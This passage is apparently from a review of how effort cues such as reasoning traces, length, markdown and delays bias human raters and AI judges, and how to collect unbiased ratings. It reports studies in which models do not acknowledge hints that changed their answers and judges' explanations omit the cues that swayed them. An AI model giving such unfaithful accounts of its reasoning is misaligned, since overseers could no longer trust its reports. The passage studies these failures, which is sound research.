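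Repeated checking in a reasoning trace is some reason for suspicion. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined traces from ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. Across a model's repeated attempts at the same question, shorter traces and traces with less review of earlier steps were more often correct.

But a reader usually sees only one attempt, and models also check their work extensively on easy problems. One problem in the ReTrace study required only adding 48 and half of 48, yet checking and refinement made up 65% of the steps in the trace. A reader who took all that checking as a sign of trouble would distrust the model on a problem it should solve easily.

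### Why a trace may not explain the answer

A reasoning trace can contain errors that don't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the steps in a trace depend on one another, finds that models often abandon or ignore their mistakes. In a set of errors that later steps did not use, 40% went unused because the model tried a different approach and 33% because it explicitly corrected an earlier step. A reader who rejects an answer at the first error will therefore reject some correct answers.

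A trace can also leave out something that influenced the answer. A model's answer depends on the question and the model's training as well as on the trace, and nothing ensures that the trace records all of these influences. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the traces of three reasoning models, which then continued as if they had written the hints themselves. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the models' answers, but when asked, the models systematically failed to acknowledge the influence.

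Whether the visible reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer may not matter to someone checking if the answer is correct, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it. It matters more to a reader who can't follow the argument and takes careful-looking text as evidence of a careful process. It also matters to anyone who wants to know why a model gave an answer, for instance whether it relied on a hint or a bias.

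Traces also don't have to be readable to improve a model's accuracy. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that training on DeepSeek R1's traces improved other models' accuracy more than training on summaries or simpler traces. But people rated R1's traces the hardest to understand and the most demanding to read. That difficulty may be why participants in the exam study found R1's traces less helpful than explanations written for a reader.

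### Content or mere presence

An explanation might affect people through its content or simply by being there. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) cite earlier evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust, whether or not that trust is warranted. In their own study, as Palod and colleagues summarise it, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general knowledge questions. People relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Since people reacted to inconsistencies, the content must have had some effect too.

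The presence of a trace can make people more willing to accept answers, but it can't by itself help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. So if the apparent gain in d′ in the exam study is real, something else must have caused it. The obvious candidate is the content of the trace. But if the model wrote more when it was struggling, readers could also have used the trace's length as a cue, without following the argument. Or the trace may have led them to spend longer thinking about the problem.

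Researchers can test whether the mere presence of an explanation affects people by using placebic explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared these with useful explanations for people solving chess puzzles. Participants were about equally satisfied with both, but those who received the useful ones scored significantly higher. Placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so mere presence had no clear effect on satisfaction. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a follow-up, cites another study in which placebic explanations could lead people to trust a system wrongly. The chess experiment did not test whether people could tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

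In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) showed AI judges predictions of household electricity use, some paired with an explanation of a different prediction. The judges' confidence rose whether or not the explanation matched, but their accuracy did not improve. The same control would suit studies of reasoning traces well, though the result may not apply to human readers.

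A persuasive explanation can also mislead people more than an empty one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) randomly assigned people to see an AI label news headlines or trivia statements as true or false, with or without a reason. As the title says, deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones. A control with meaningless text would show only the effect of having an explanation, and would miss the additional harm that a well-argued false one can do.

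None of the experiments with people and reasoning traces described here included a placebic trace. To separate the possible effects, researchers could show the same answers, half of them wrong, in five ways:

| Version | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The baseline |
| Answer with its own trace | The combined effect of content, length and presence |
| Answer with a trace of equal length from a similar problem | The effect of presence when the content is irrelevant |
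| Answer with its own trace in scrambled order | The effect of a coherent argument, since the words stay the same |
| Answer with vague text about planning and checking, of equal length | The effect of apparent effort without evidence |

If the vague text raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, the presence of a trace would be enough to persuade people. If only the answer's own trace raised d′, the measure of how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, readers would be using its content. The researchers would also need to make all traces the same length, or at least match the average length for right and wrong answers, so that readers couldn't use length as a clue.

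Readers who notice that something is wrong with an irrelevant or scrambled trace may become suspicious and accept fewer answers than they would with no trace. This could hide any reassurance readers get from simply seeing a trace, so the vague text is probably the best test of that effect. Asking participants afterwards what they thought of the trace would show how many had noticed a problem.

In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) plan an experiment that could include such a condition. They will compare ordinary chat, chat that shows the model's raw reasoning, and a workspace where users can inspect and revise the reasoning. Some of the advice will be correct and some incorrect, and they intend to report how often people accept incorrect advice and reject correct advice.

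## Are AI judges swayed by the same cues?

Developers now use AI judges to rate and compare answers and to supply reward signals for training, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. If an AI judge favours a cue, that preference can enter the training data even when no human rates the answers.

AI judges are also easier to test than people. Someone who has already read an answer can't judge it afresh with a cue added. An AI judge can receive the same answer with and without the cue in separate requests, with no memory carried between them. Its verdicts may still vary across identical requests, so a careful test also repeats some requests unchanged. Response time is the only cue that can't be added this way, because the judge sees only text.

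### Showing the judge the reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten AI judges to check answers with and without the reasoning traces behind them. The main test used 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 23.2% of them correctly. Each judge had to reply with only "certain" if it was sure an answer was correct or "uncertain" if not, so it could not reason first.

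With Qwen3-8B as the judge, including the trace raised the pass rate from 57.8% to 88.0%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, including it lowered the pass rate from 43.0% to 18.8%.

Tu and colleagues define "overconfidence" as the share of wrong answers that a judge passes, but their figures add up only if it is the share of all answers that are wrong and passed. For example, Qwen3-8B passed 88.0% of answers, which is the sum of its 65.8% overconfidence and the 22.2% of answers that were correct and passed. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, its false acceptance rate was 65.8 / 76.8, or 86%. The table converts the other figures in the same way and adds discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c). Each cell shows the value without the trace, then with it.

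| Judge | Model that answered | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 2.59 → 0.42 | −0.10 → −0.55 |

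The trace made Qwen3-8B far more lenient, while Claude and DeepSeek became stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use a trace as evidence, and Claude's verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers did rise from 75.8% to 84.0% correct. But most of these answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy just by rejecting more of them. The ability to tell right from wrong answers, measured by d′, fell for all ten judges on these questions. Most of the drops are small, and the judges all saw the same answers, so this is weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be.

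DeepSeek-V3.1's traces led Claude to accept far more of its wrong answers and somewhat fewer of its correct ones (last row of the table). GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, traces will be most misleading when the model under review is capable.

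Results on easy problems can hide the effect. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of school arithmetic problems correctly. When it judged those answers, its accuracy rose from 75.2% without the trace to 94.6% with it, but it accepted almost everything, including 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the trace. On a balanced set of 140 answers to harder mathematics problems, its false acceptance rate rose from 53% to 84%. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people checking exam solutions accepted about as many wrong answers with a trace as without one. A weak AI judge may therefore be easier to sway than a person, though the tasks differed.

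The reply format may have affected these results, because a judge that thought an answer was probably right but wasn't sure had to reply "uncertain". Claude's threshold for accepting answers also seems to have been unstable. Without traces, it accepted 91% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers but only 36% of those from the larger Qwen3-14B.

AI judges that reason before giving a verdict may be less easily swayed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares a model's verdicts with its thinking mode on and off, and finds the verdicts more robust to every cue tested, including length, when thinking is on.

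### Fluency, facts and claims of effort

Tu and colleagues tested what in a trace sways a judge by editing Qwen3-8B's traces and leaving its answers unchanged. They disrupted fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one stating that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. They then tested factuality by making some of these sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of answers that passed when the sentences came at the start of the trace, where 44.8% of the answers were correct.

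| Judge | Original trace | Four true sentences added | One of the four false | All sentences altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

For three of the four judges, the irrelevant sentences alone lowered the pass rate by 23 to 30 percentage points, so these judges were not assessing only the answer. Making the sentences false had a smaller and less consistent effect. With the true sentences added, GPT-4o passed only 18.4% of answers, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. DeepSeek rejected nearly all of them. At the end of the trace, the same sentences lowered pass rates less: Qwen3-8B still passed 86.0% of answers and GPT-4o passed 39.2%.

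The test doesn't completely isolate fluency, because a sudden remark about the Earth's orbit may look like a malfunction. The false sentences were also irrelevant to the argument, so the results don't show whether judges notice errors that affect an argument.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases that merely imitate careful thought, such as "wait, let me think", significantly influenced reasoning models acting as judges.

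Xu and colleagues tested false claims of effort by adding a statement to each answer that it had been carefully revised and professionally refined. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring answers from 1 to 10, gave higher scores with the statement on all nine benchmarks, by an average of 0.78 points. The increase was smallest for school arithmetic (0.41) and largest for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions (1.15). This fits the idea that claims of effort sway judges more when quality is hard to check, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too. Stronger judges seem less susceptible. Across five kinds of favourable cue, including this one, GPT-4.1's scores rose by an average of only 0.02 points.

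### Do AI judges like markdown more than people do?

A preference for formatted answers isn't necessarily a fault in an AI judge, because people may find them easier to read. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) therefore compared AI judges with human readers. Two people and five AI judges assessed the same 30 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in markdown (with headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was in plain prose.

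| Reader | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Unlike the people, the judges could call a tie, so Llama's 17-point gap understates its preference. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown 96% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, the same rate as the people.

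The human evidence in this comparison is very limited. One of the two readers was Soumik, who knew the purpose of the test, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. Soumik puts the margin of error for the human figure at about 13 points. All four AI judges would still exceed the top of that range, but the margin doesn't account for how much two other readers might differ from these two.

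Some of the judges' preference for markdown may also be justified. In a larger set of 50 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 always favoured markdown for mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference between formats for creative writing. Headings and lists probably help more in a technical answer than in a story. Thirty pairs are too few to tell whether people's preferences vary in the same way.

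Asking the judges to analyse the answers step by step before choosing reduced their preference for markdown but did not remove it. Markdown's lead over prose fell from 68 to 49 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 76 to 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Length is no longer always an advantage

AI judges differ more over length. Soumik paired 50 short answers with versions that were nearly three times as long on average but were meant to add no facts. Llama chose the longer version more often than the shorter one, by 44 percentage points, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 40 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 24. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter version slightly more often, by 4 and 12 points, but 50 pairs are too few to distinguish these differences from no preference.

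All five judges preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. Given a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length, they chose the full one 88% to 100% of the time. Asking for step-by-step analysis had helped with markdown, but it did not help with padding. With it, GPT-4o went from a 4-point lean towards shorter answers to a 26-point lean towards longer ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that a thinking mode makes judges more robust to length, but prompting a model for analysis differs from training it to reason, and the tests used different answers.

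Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer an account of why judges favour longer answers. They divide the quality a judge perceives into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x).

Here z is an answer to question x. D is the answer's desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length. H is its "information mass", measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. H is usually higher for longer answers.

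To test the account, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Answers pasted three times, which made them longer but no more informative, won less than half the time. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost. When told to be detailed, GPT-4 wrote answers that beat the originals, while concise answers lost. Answers written from a prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic won 70% of comparisons on one benchmark.

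So the judge did not reward word count alone. But entropy doesn't measure whether information is true or whether the reader needs it, and an invented detail can raise entropy as much as a real one. The account explains how length can lead a judge to prefer an answer, but it doesn't show that the longer answer was better.

A small difference in length can accompany a large advantage with AI judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losers. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the average gap shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57%. One extra word can hardly persuade a judge, so part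 of the original advantage probably came from something else that longer summaries shared. The study did not compare the AI judges with people.

The newest judges often penalise extra length. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five recent judges in October 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They padded each answer in turn and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the request without padding. They called this a bias only if they were confident that the padding changed more than 5% of verdicts.

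Padding the better answer biased all five judges against it, even though they were instructed to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge in the same test, favored padding. Earlier tests usually padded only the worse answer, which can't reveal a bias against padding because a judge with that bias will pass easily and may even look more accurate.

Some of the changed verdicts may have been right. The better answer was better mainly because it was clearer, and padding can make an answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that such rewrites may change more than the intended property, and they had no human judgments of the rewritten answers. Still, the earlier tests of reward models found a similar problem. Several newer models gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy.

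### Judges seldom mention the cue

Developers often ask an AI judge to explain its verdict, but the explanation may leave out what changed the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this with six judges from 2024 and 2025. They attached labels such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)" to pairs of answers. Then they swapped the labels and checked whether the verdict changed and whether the judge's explanation mentioned the label.

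Swapping the labels changed how often judges chose the first answer by an average of 18 percentage points for factual questions and 23 for creative writing. The judges' explanations mentioned the label about 10% of the time for factual questions and 2% for creative writing. In the creative writing test, the date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, but its explanations never mentioned them.

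A judge can also mention a label that has little effect. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B referred to them in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but its choices barely changed. Whether an explanation mentions a cue is therefore poor evidence of whether the cue affected the verdict. The labels described an answer's source, date or author, not the effort behind it, so the evidence for effort cues is indirect. The influence of length and layout may be even easier to miss, because a judge can describe them as thoroughness or clarity.

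A model's internal activity may reveal more about whether a cue swayed its judgment than its explanation does. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the activations inside Llama-3.1-8B to identify when an unfavourable cue would lower a score. On three benchmarks it had not seen, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

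Cues can also move a judge's score without changing its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In tests of position, emotional tone, citations and claimed majorities, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 points on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the winner. Counting only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, which would affect training if a developer used the probability as a reward.

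### When could an AI judge replace a person?

An AI judge is most promising when it can work out the answer itself. Without seeing the reasoning trace, GPT-4o accepted only one of the 70 wrong answers in the balanced mathematics set and was right about 96% of the time overall. With the trace, it accepted six. Withholding the trace from a judge this capable would have avoided a few errors.

An AI judge that can't solve the problem may, much like the human rater it replaces, have to go by how convincing the answer looks. The experiments with DeepSeek's traces suggest that even a strong judge can then accept most wrong answers. Replacing the human with such a judge would make the ratings cheaper but not more reliable.

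Agreement with human raters can't show whether an AI judge is assessing quality or being swayed by the same cues. Soumik's best setup, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 71% of human votes on a common benchmark. But if people voted for an answer because of its layout, a judge that shares their preference will agree with them more often. A better test uses pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. On such a set, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 74% of the time, and 87% when it analysed the answers first.

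Combining several judges may not remove the fault either. Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed decision models and the 2026 AI judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. If judges make the same mistakes, a majority vote will repeat them. Before replacing human raters with an AI judge, a developer should test it on answers known to be right or wrong from the intended task, adding each cue first to the better answer and then to the worse one.

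## How can ratings be collected so that effort cues do not bias them?

Developers who collect ratings can hide an effort cue from raters, or change the questions, instructions or pay. Hiding a cue does little harm if the cue carries no information about the answer, like a delay caused by a busy server, but more if a competent checker could have used it to find an error.

### Equal delay

Copilot Arena, a free tool that suggests code inside a programmer's editor, hides differences in response time between models. It requests completions from two models, waits until both have finished, and shows them together in random order (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Copilot Arena*). The programmer votes by accepting one with a keystroke.

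Releasing both completions at the same time removes any difference in delay that could favour one of them, though Chi and colleagues did not compare votes with and without simultaneous release. The slower model sets the wait for both, and programmers became less likely to accept either completion as the wait grew. Chi and colleagues therefore chose slow pairs of models less often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

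When raters are paid, developers can easily avoid bias from how answers load by generating both answers in advance and showing them complete. On Scale AI, slower-loading answers tended to get more votes even though the two answers are streamed in tandem. Both answers should also appear in the same way, because visitors to compar:IA voted against answers that appeared all at once when the other answer appeared gradually.

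### Hidden reasoning and plain layout

Hiding reasoning traces from raters prevents the traces from swaying their votes. This suits preference data well when the reward model will also see only the answers, but for oversight it may discard useful evidence. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, the full trace seemed to help readers recognise correct answers. A developer could instead show every answer with an explanation in one standard form, such as the two-sided explanation from that study, though this may hide a mistake visible in the original trace. A developer could also record one judgment before the rater opens the trace and another afterwards.

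Expertise may not protect raters from plausible reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutoring decisions by tutors and crowd workers. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. People who saw no AI suggestion made fewer errors on the same questions.

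Stripping formatting prevents headings and bold type from swaying raters, but it also ruins tables and may make errors harder to find. Reformatting both answers in the same style would avoid most of this damage. Scale AI instead keeps each model's own formatting, and models such as o3, which don't consistently use markdown, tended to rank lower.

It's unclear how much human votes would change without formatting. In Soumik's comparison of markdown with prose, one of the two human readers chose markdown for 14 of 30 pairs, a pattern Soumik calls indistinguishable from random clicking. Judging from the combined figure, the other reader chose it about 20 times.

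### Pairs of similar length

Pairing answers of similar length prevents raters from choosing one just because it is longer. It also removes the need to assume how length affects preference, since that effect varies between datasets. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that human raters tended to favour the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. On Scale AI's service, answers won 20% of comparisons when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer.

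The main drawback of matching answers by length is that it excludes pairs in which the longer answer is better because it says more. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour thorough answers, so preference and length may be genuinely correlated. A reward model trained only on matched pairs would learn little about when extra length helps and when it is excessive.

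Length can also be a sign of errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites studies that found more factual errors in later parts of a text, though another study found that longer descriptions did not contain more invented details. Matching responses by length hides this evidence as well.

Answers of equal length can still differ in other cues. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that correcting for length during training left a second biased attribute in place, and the same should hold for pairs matched by length. A developer could match most pairs by length, add some that differ, and have experts judge whether the extra text is useful.

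### Hidden model names

Chatbot Arena and Scale AI hide the models' names until after the vote. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much such information affects people's impressions. They showed 162 people in the United States a page describing the model each was about to use, with its name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity.

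The description was often false. Each participant used one of three GPT models or one of three Claude models, and the page described one of the three models in the same family. Each family had nine combinations of used and described model, with nine people in each. Of all participants, 54 read about a better model than the one they used (oversold), 54 about a worse one (undersold), and 54 about the right one.

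| Description | Usefulness and ease of use, before use (of 5) | Intelligence, before use (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms. Then they rated the model again. The gap in ratings between the oversold and undersold groups had narrowed but not closed, even though the oversold group had used weaker models on average.

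The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored. Quality rose by 0.14 standard deviations for each step from undersold to oversold (p = 0.28, 95% interval roughly −0.11 to 0.39), so a modest effect remains possible. It rose by 0.44 for each step up in the actual model. Meeting participants' expectations predicted how their ratings changed, but the quality of the work did not. Overselling a model can therefore raise its ratings at first and then cause them to fall part of the way back.

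Morabito and colleagues conclude that anyone who collects user judgments should hide the model's identity or measure what users expected. But each participant rated only one model and did not judge whether answers were correct, so the experiment can't show that model names make people accept more wrong answers. The experiment also did not separately test the label "reasoning model", which could act as an effort cue because it implies that the model worked through the answer, even if raters never see the reasoning.

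Authorship labels also influence choices between texts. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models choosing between literary passages both favoured those labelled as human-written. The labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' by 34.3. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that a score for Claude's texts fell from 60% when they were labelled as Claude's to about 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. Developers should therefore hide names from AI judges too.

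Hiding model names has little downside in preference votes, but raters may still recognise a model by its style. This is especially likely on Scale AI's service, where one answer always comes from the model the user has just been talking to. In oversight, a name can be useful evidence, because a more lenient threshold is appropriate for a reliable model. Showing the model's measured accuracy on similar tasks would give raters this information without the influence of its reputation.

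### Separate questions about correctness

Wang and colleagues published the full rater guidelines for their HelpSteer3 dataset, which separate correctness from preference. Before comparing two answers, raters score each one from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity, verbosity, and overall helpfulness. They can search the web to check facts but can't use AI tools.

Under the guidelines, raters should also usually ignore length when choosing between answers, mark down irrelevant detail as a lack of clarity, and slightly prefer the shorter answer in a tie. However, they should generally favour answers whose formatting makes them easier to read.

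Even with these rules, the answers raters chose were longer on average than the ones they rejected. The gap might have been larger without the rules, but Wang and colleagues did not collect a comparison set. About 31% of raters' written reasons contained a word about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough", while 49% contained one about correctness. Words like "thorough" can describe a real merit, so their use doesn't prove that raters broke the rules.

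One weakness is that correctness and completeness share a score, so a longer answer can gain points for covering more even if it contains an error. Raters should answer a separate question only about whether the answer is true, and do so before stating a preference, so that their preference has less influence on that judgment. This takes more time, and it can't make people better at checking. The raters in the exam study were asked directly about correctness and still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

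Agreement between raters does not guard against effort bias either. Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar ratings of each pair and discarded pairs where even those differed widely. This removes careless ratings but preserves any bias that most raters share.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Raters may judge more independently if they give their own answer first. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which prompting people to deliberate reduced over-reliance, although people rated those systems less favourably.

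*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggests that the timing matters. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In the first study, participants declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another, where the advice appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

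A "can't tell" button may do little once raters have seen the AI's answer. They could instead give their own answer, or say they don't know, before they see the AI's. This takes extra time and helps little if they can't attempt the question. It may also make them defensive, as with the people in Berger and colleagues' data, who seldom gave up a verdict they had already reached. Raters might then simply reject too many answers instead of accepting too many, so a test of this method should include correct answers as well as wrong ones.

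### Known answers and pay for accuracy

Developers can check raters' work by mixing in items with known answers, often called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 90 people, who each chose the safer of two answers to nine prompts. Two of the prompts were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. These two looked like all the others for 45 people, while the other 45 saw the same two with an instruction to choose a particular answer.

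The disguised questions separated careful raters from careless ones slightly better. People who passed them were right on 92.2% of the remaining items, compared with 81.1% for those who failed at least one. With the instructions added, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus made people work harder.

Liu and colleagues chose golden questions on which a reward model was most certain. If the reward model favours long answers, it may be most certain when the longer answer is right, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. A better set would place each cue on the right answer half the time and on the wrong answer the other half, so that a rater who only followed the cue would score 50%.

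A bonus also gives raters a reason to do just enough to pass. Even a rater who does the intended amount of work can miss the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of this shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would cut that chance by a factor of only about 2.4. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, but answering these takes rating time that could have produced new data.

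Financial stakes modestly improved accuracy in the film experiments. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". When AI advice was available, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one study, 11% to 16% in another, and 7% to 14% in a third. In the first two studies, participants with neither AI advice nor stakes were right 28% of the time. Because the AI's advice was almost always wrong, participants who trusted it less tended to do better. The experiments therefore can't show whether the stakes helped people tell good advice from bad.

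Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar limit when they combined incentives with feedback on each item. People still followed wrong AI answers, though accurate AI increased the gains from incentives. *Is That Clear?*, however, cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile. Extra pay probably works best when raters can check an answer but otherwise wouldn't.

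Paying raters for accuracy also requires knowing the correct answers. Paying them to agree with the majority instead would reward them for sharing its biases. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, does not pay its voters and tells them they need not vote when unsure. It argues that genuine interest produces good votes. That may be true when votes measure taste, but interest gives voters little reason to check every fact.

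### Warnings and training

Warning raters about effort cues is easy, but a large experiment on flattery suggests it may not change their decisions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with an AI designed to agree with them. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three increasingly explicit warnings. The strongest warning slightly lowered the perceived quality of the AI's responses (by 0.14 standard deviations), but the warnings had little effect on how far people followed its advice. A warning that long answers can mislead might also make raters like those answers less without leading them to reject more of the wrong ones.

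Training raters is more demanding. Wang and colleagues report that raters for the original HelpSteer dataset took a course and completed trial assignments, and that only those who passed were admitted. This may have improved the ratings, but we can't tell how much of any improvement came from the course and how much from selecting better raters. To test the training itself, researchers could randomly assign some raters to practise on pairs in which the more laborious-looking answer is wrong, then compare their judgments on new questions with those of the other raters.

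### One experiment for all four cues

To decide which cues to remove, a developer needs to know how each one affects raters' acceptance of correct and wrong answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) is a partial precedent, with separate human studies of structure, jargon, length and flattery. Its instructions told raters to pay close attention to both content and formatting, which may have increased the influence of formatting. A single experiment could instead vary response time, length, visible reasoning and step-by-step formatting, and ask raters whether each answer is correct.

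Suppose researchers have 120 questions that raters can't easily solve, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They make 16 versions of every answer, covering all combinations of these settings:

| Cue | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Text appears after 2 seconds | Text appears after 12 seconds |
| Length | Original answer | Same answer, padded to twice the length |
| Trace | Hidden | Shown |
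| Layout | One paragraph | Same sentences as numbered steps |

The whole text appears at once after the delay, so longer answers don't take longer to arrive. Each rater sees 24 of the questions, 12 with a correct answer and 12 with a wrong one. Each question appears once, in a randomly chosen version. Raters first say whether the answer is correct and then how much they like it.

Each cue is on for about half of the judgments, so every judgment helps to estimate all four effects. The number of wrong-answer judgments needed with a cue on, and again with it off, is

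n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the false acceptance rates without and with the cue. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise from 40% to 45%, the formula gives about 1,530 judgments per arm, or 3,060 in total, which would take 255 raters. Four separate experiments would need four times as many judgments. Detecting a rise in correct acceptance from 60% to 65% takes slightly fewer, about 1,470 per arm.

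This is a minimum, because it assumes independent judgments and a single test.

| Assumption | Judgments of wrong answers per arm |
|---|---|
| Independent judgments, one test | 1,530 |
| Independent judgments, strict correction for testing four cues | 2,170 |
| One test, 12 judgments per rater with a correlation of 0.05 | 2,370 |

The last row assumes that each rater sees a cue either always or never. The number of judgments needed then grows by a factor of 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.55. In the proposed design, each rater sees every cue both on and off, so a generally lenient rater affects both arms alike and the increase should be smaller. Some increase is still needed because cues sway some people more than others. With 400 raters, the experiment would have 2,400 judgments of wrong answers per arm.

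The researchers can estimate all the effects together with a probit model, which works on the same z scale as d′:

z(probability of acceptance) = a + b·C + Σ (uₖ·Xₖ + vₖ·C·Xₖ).

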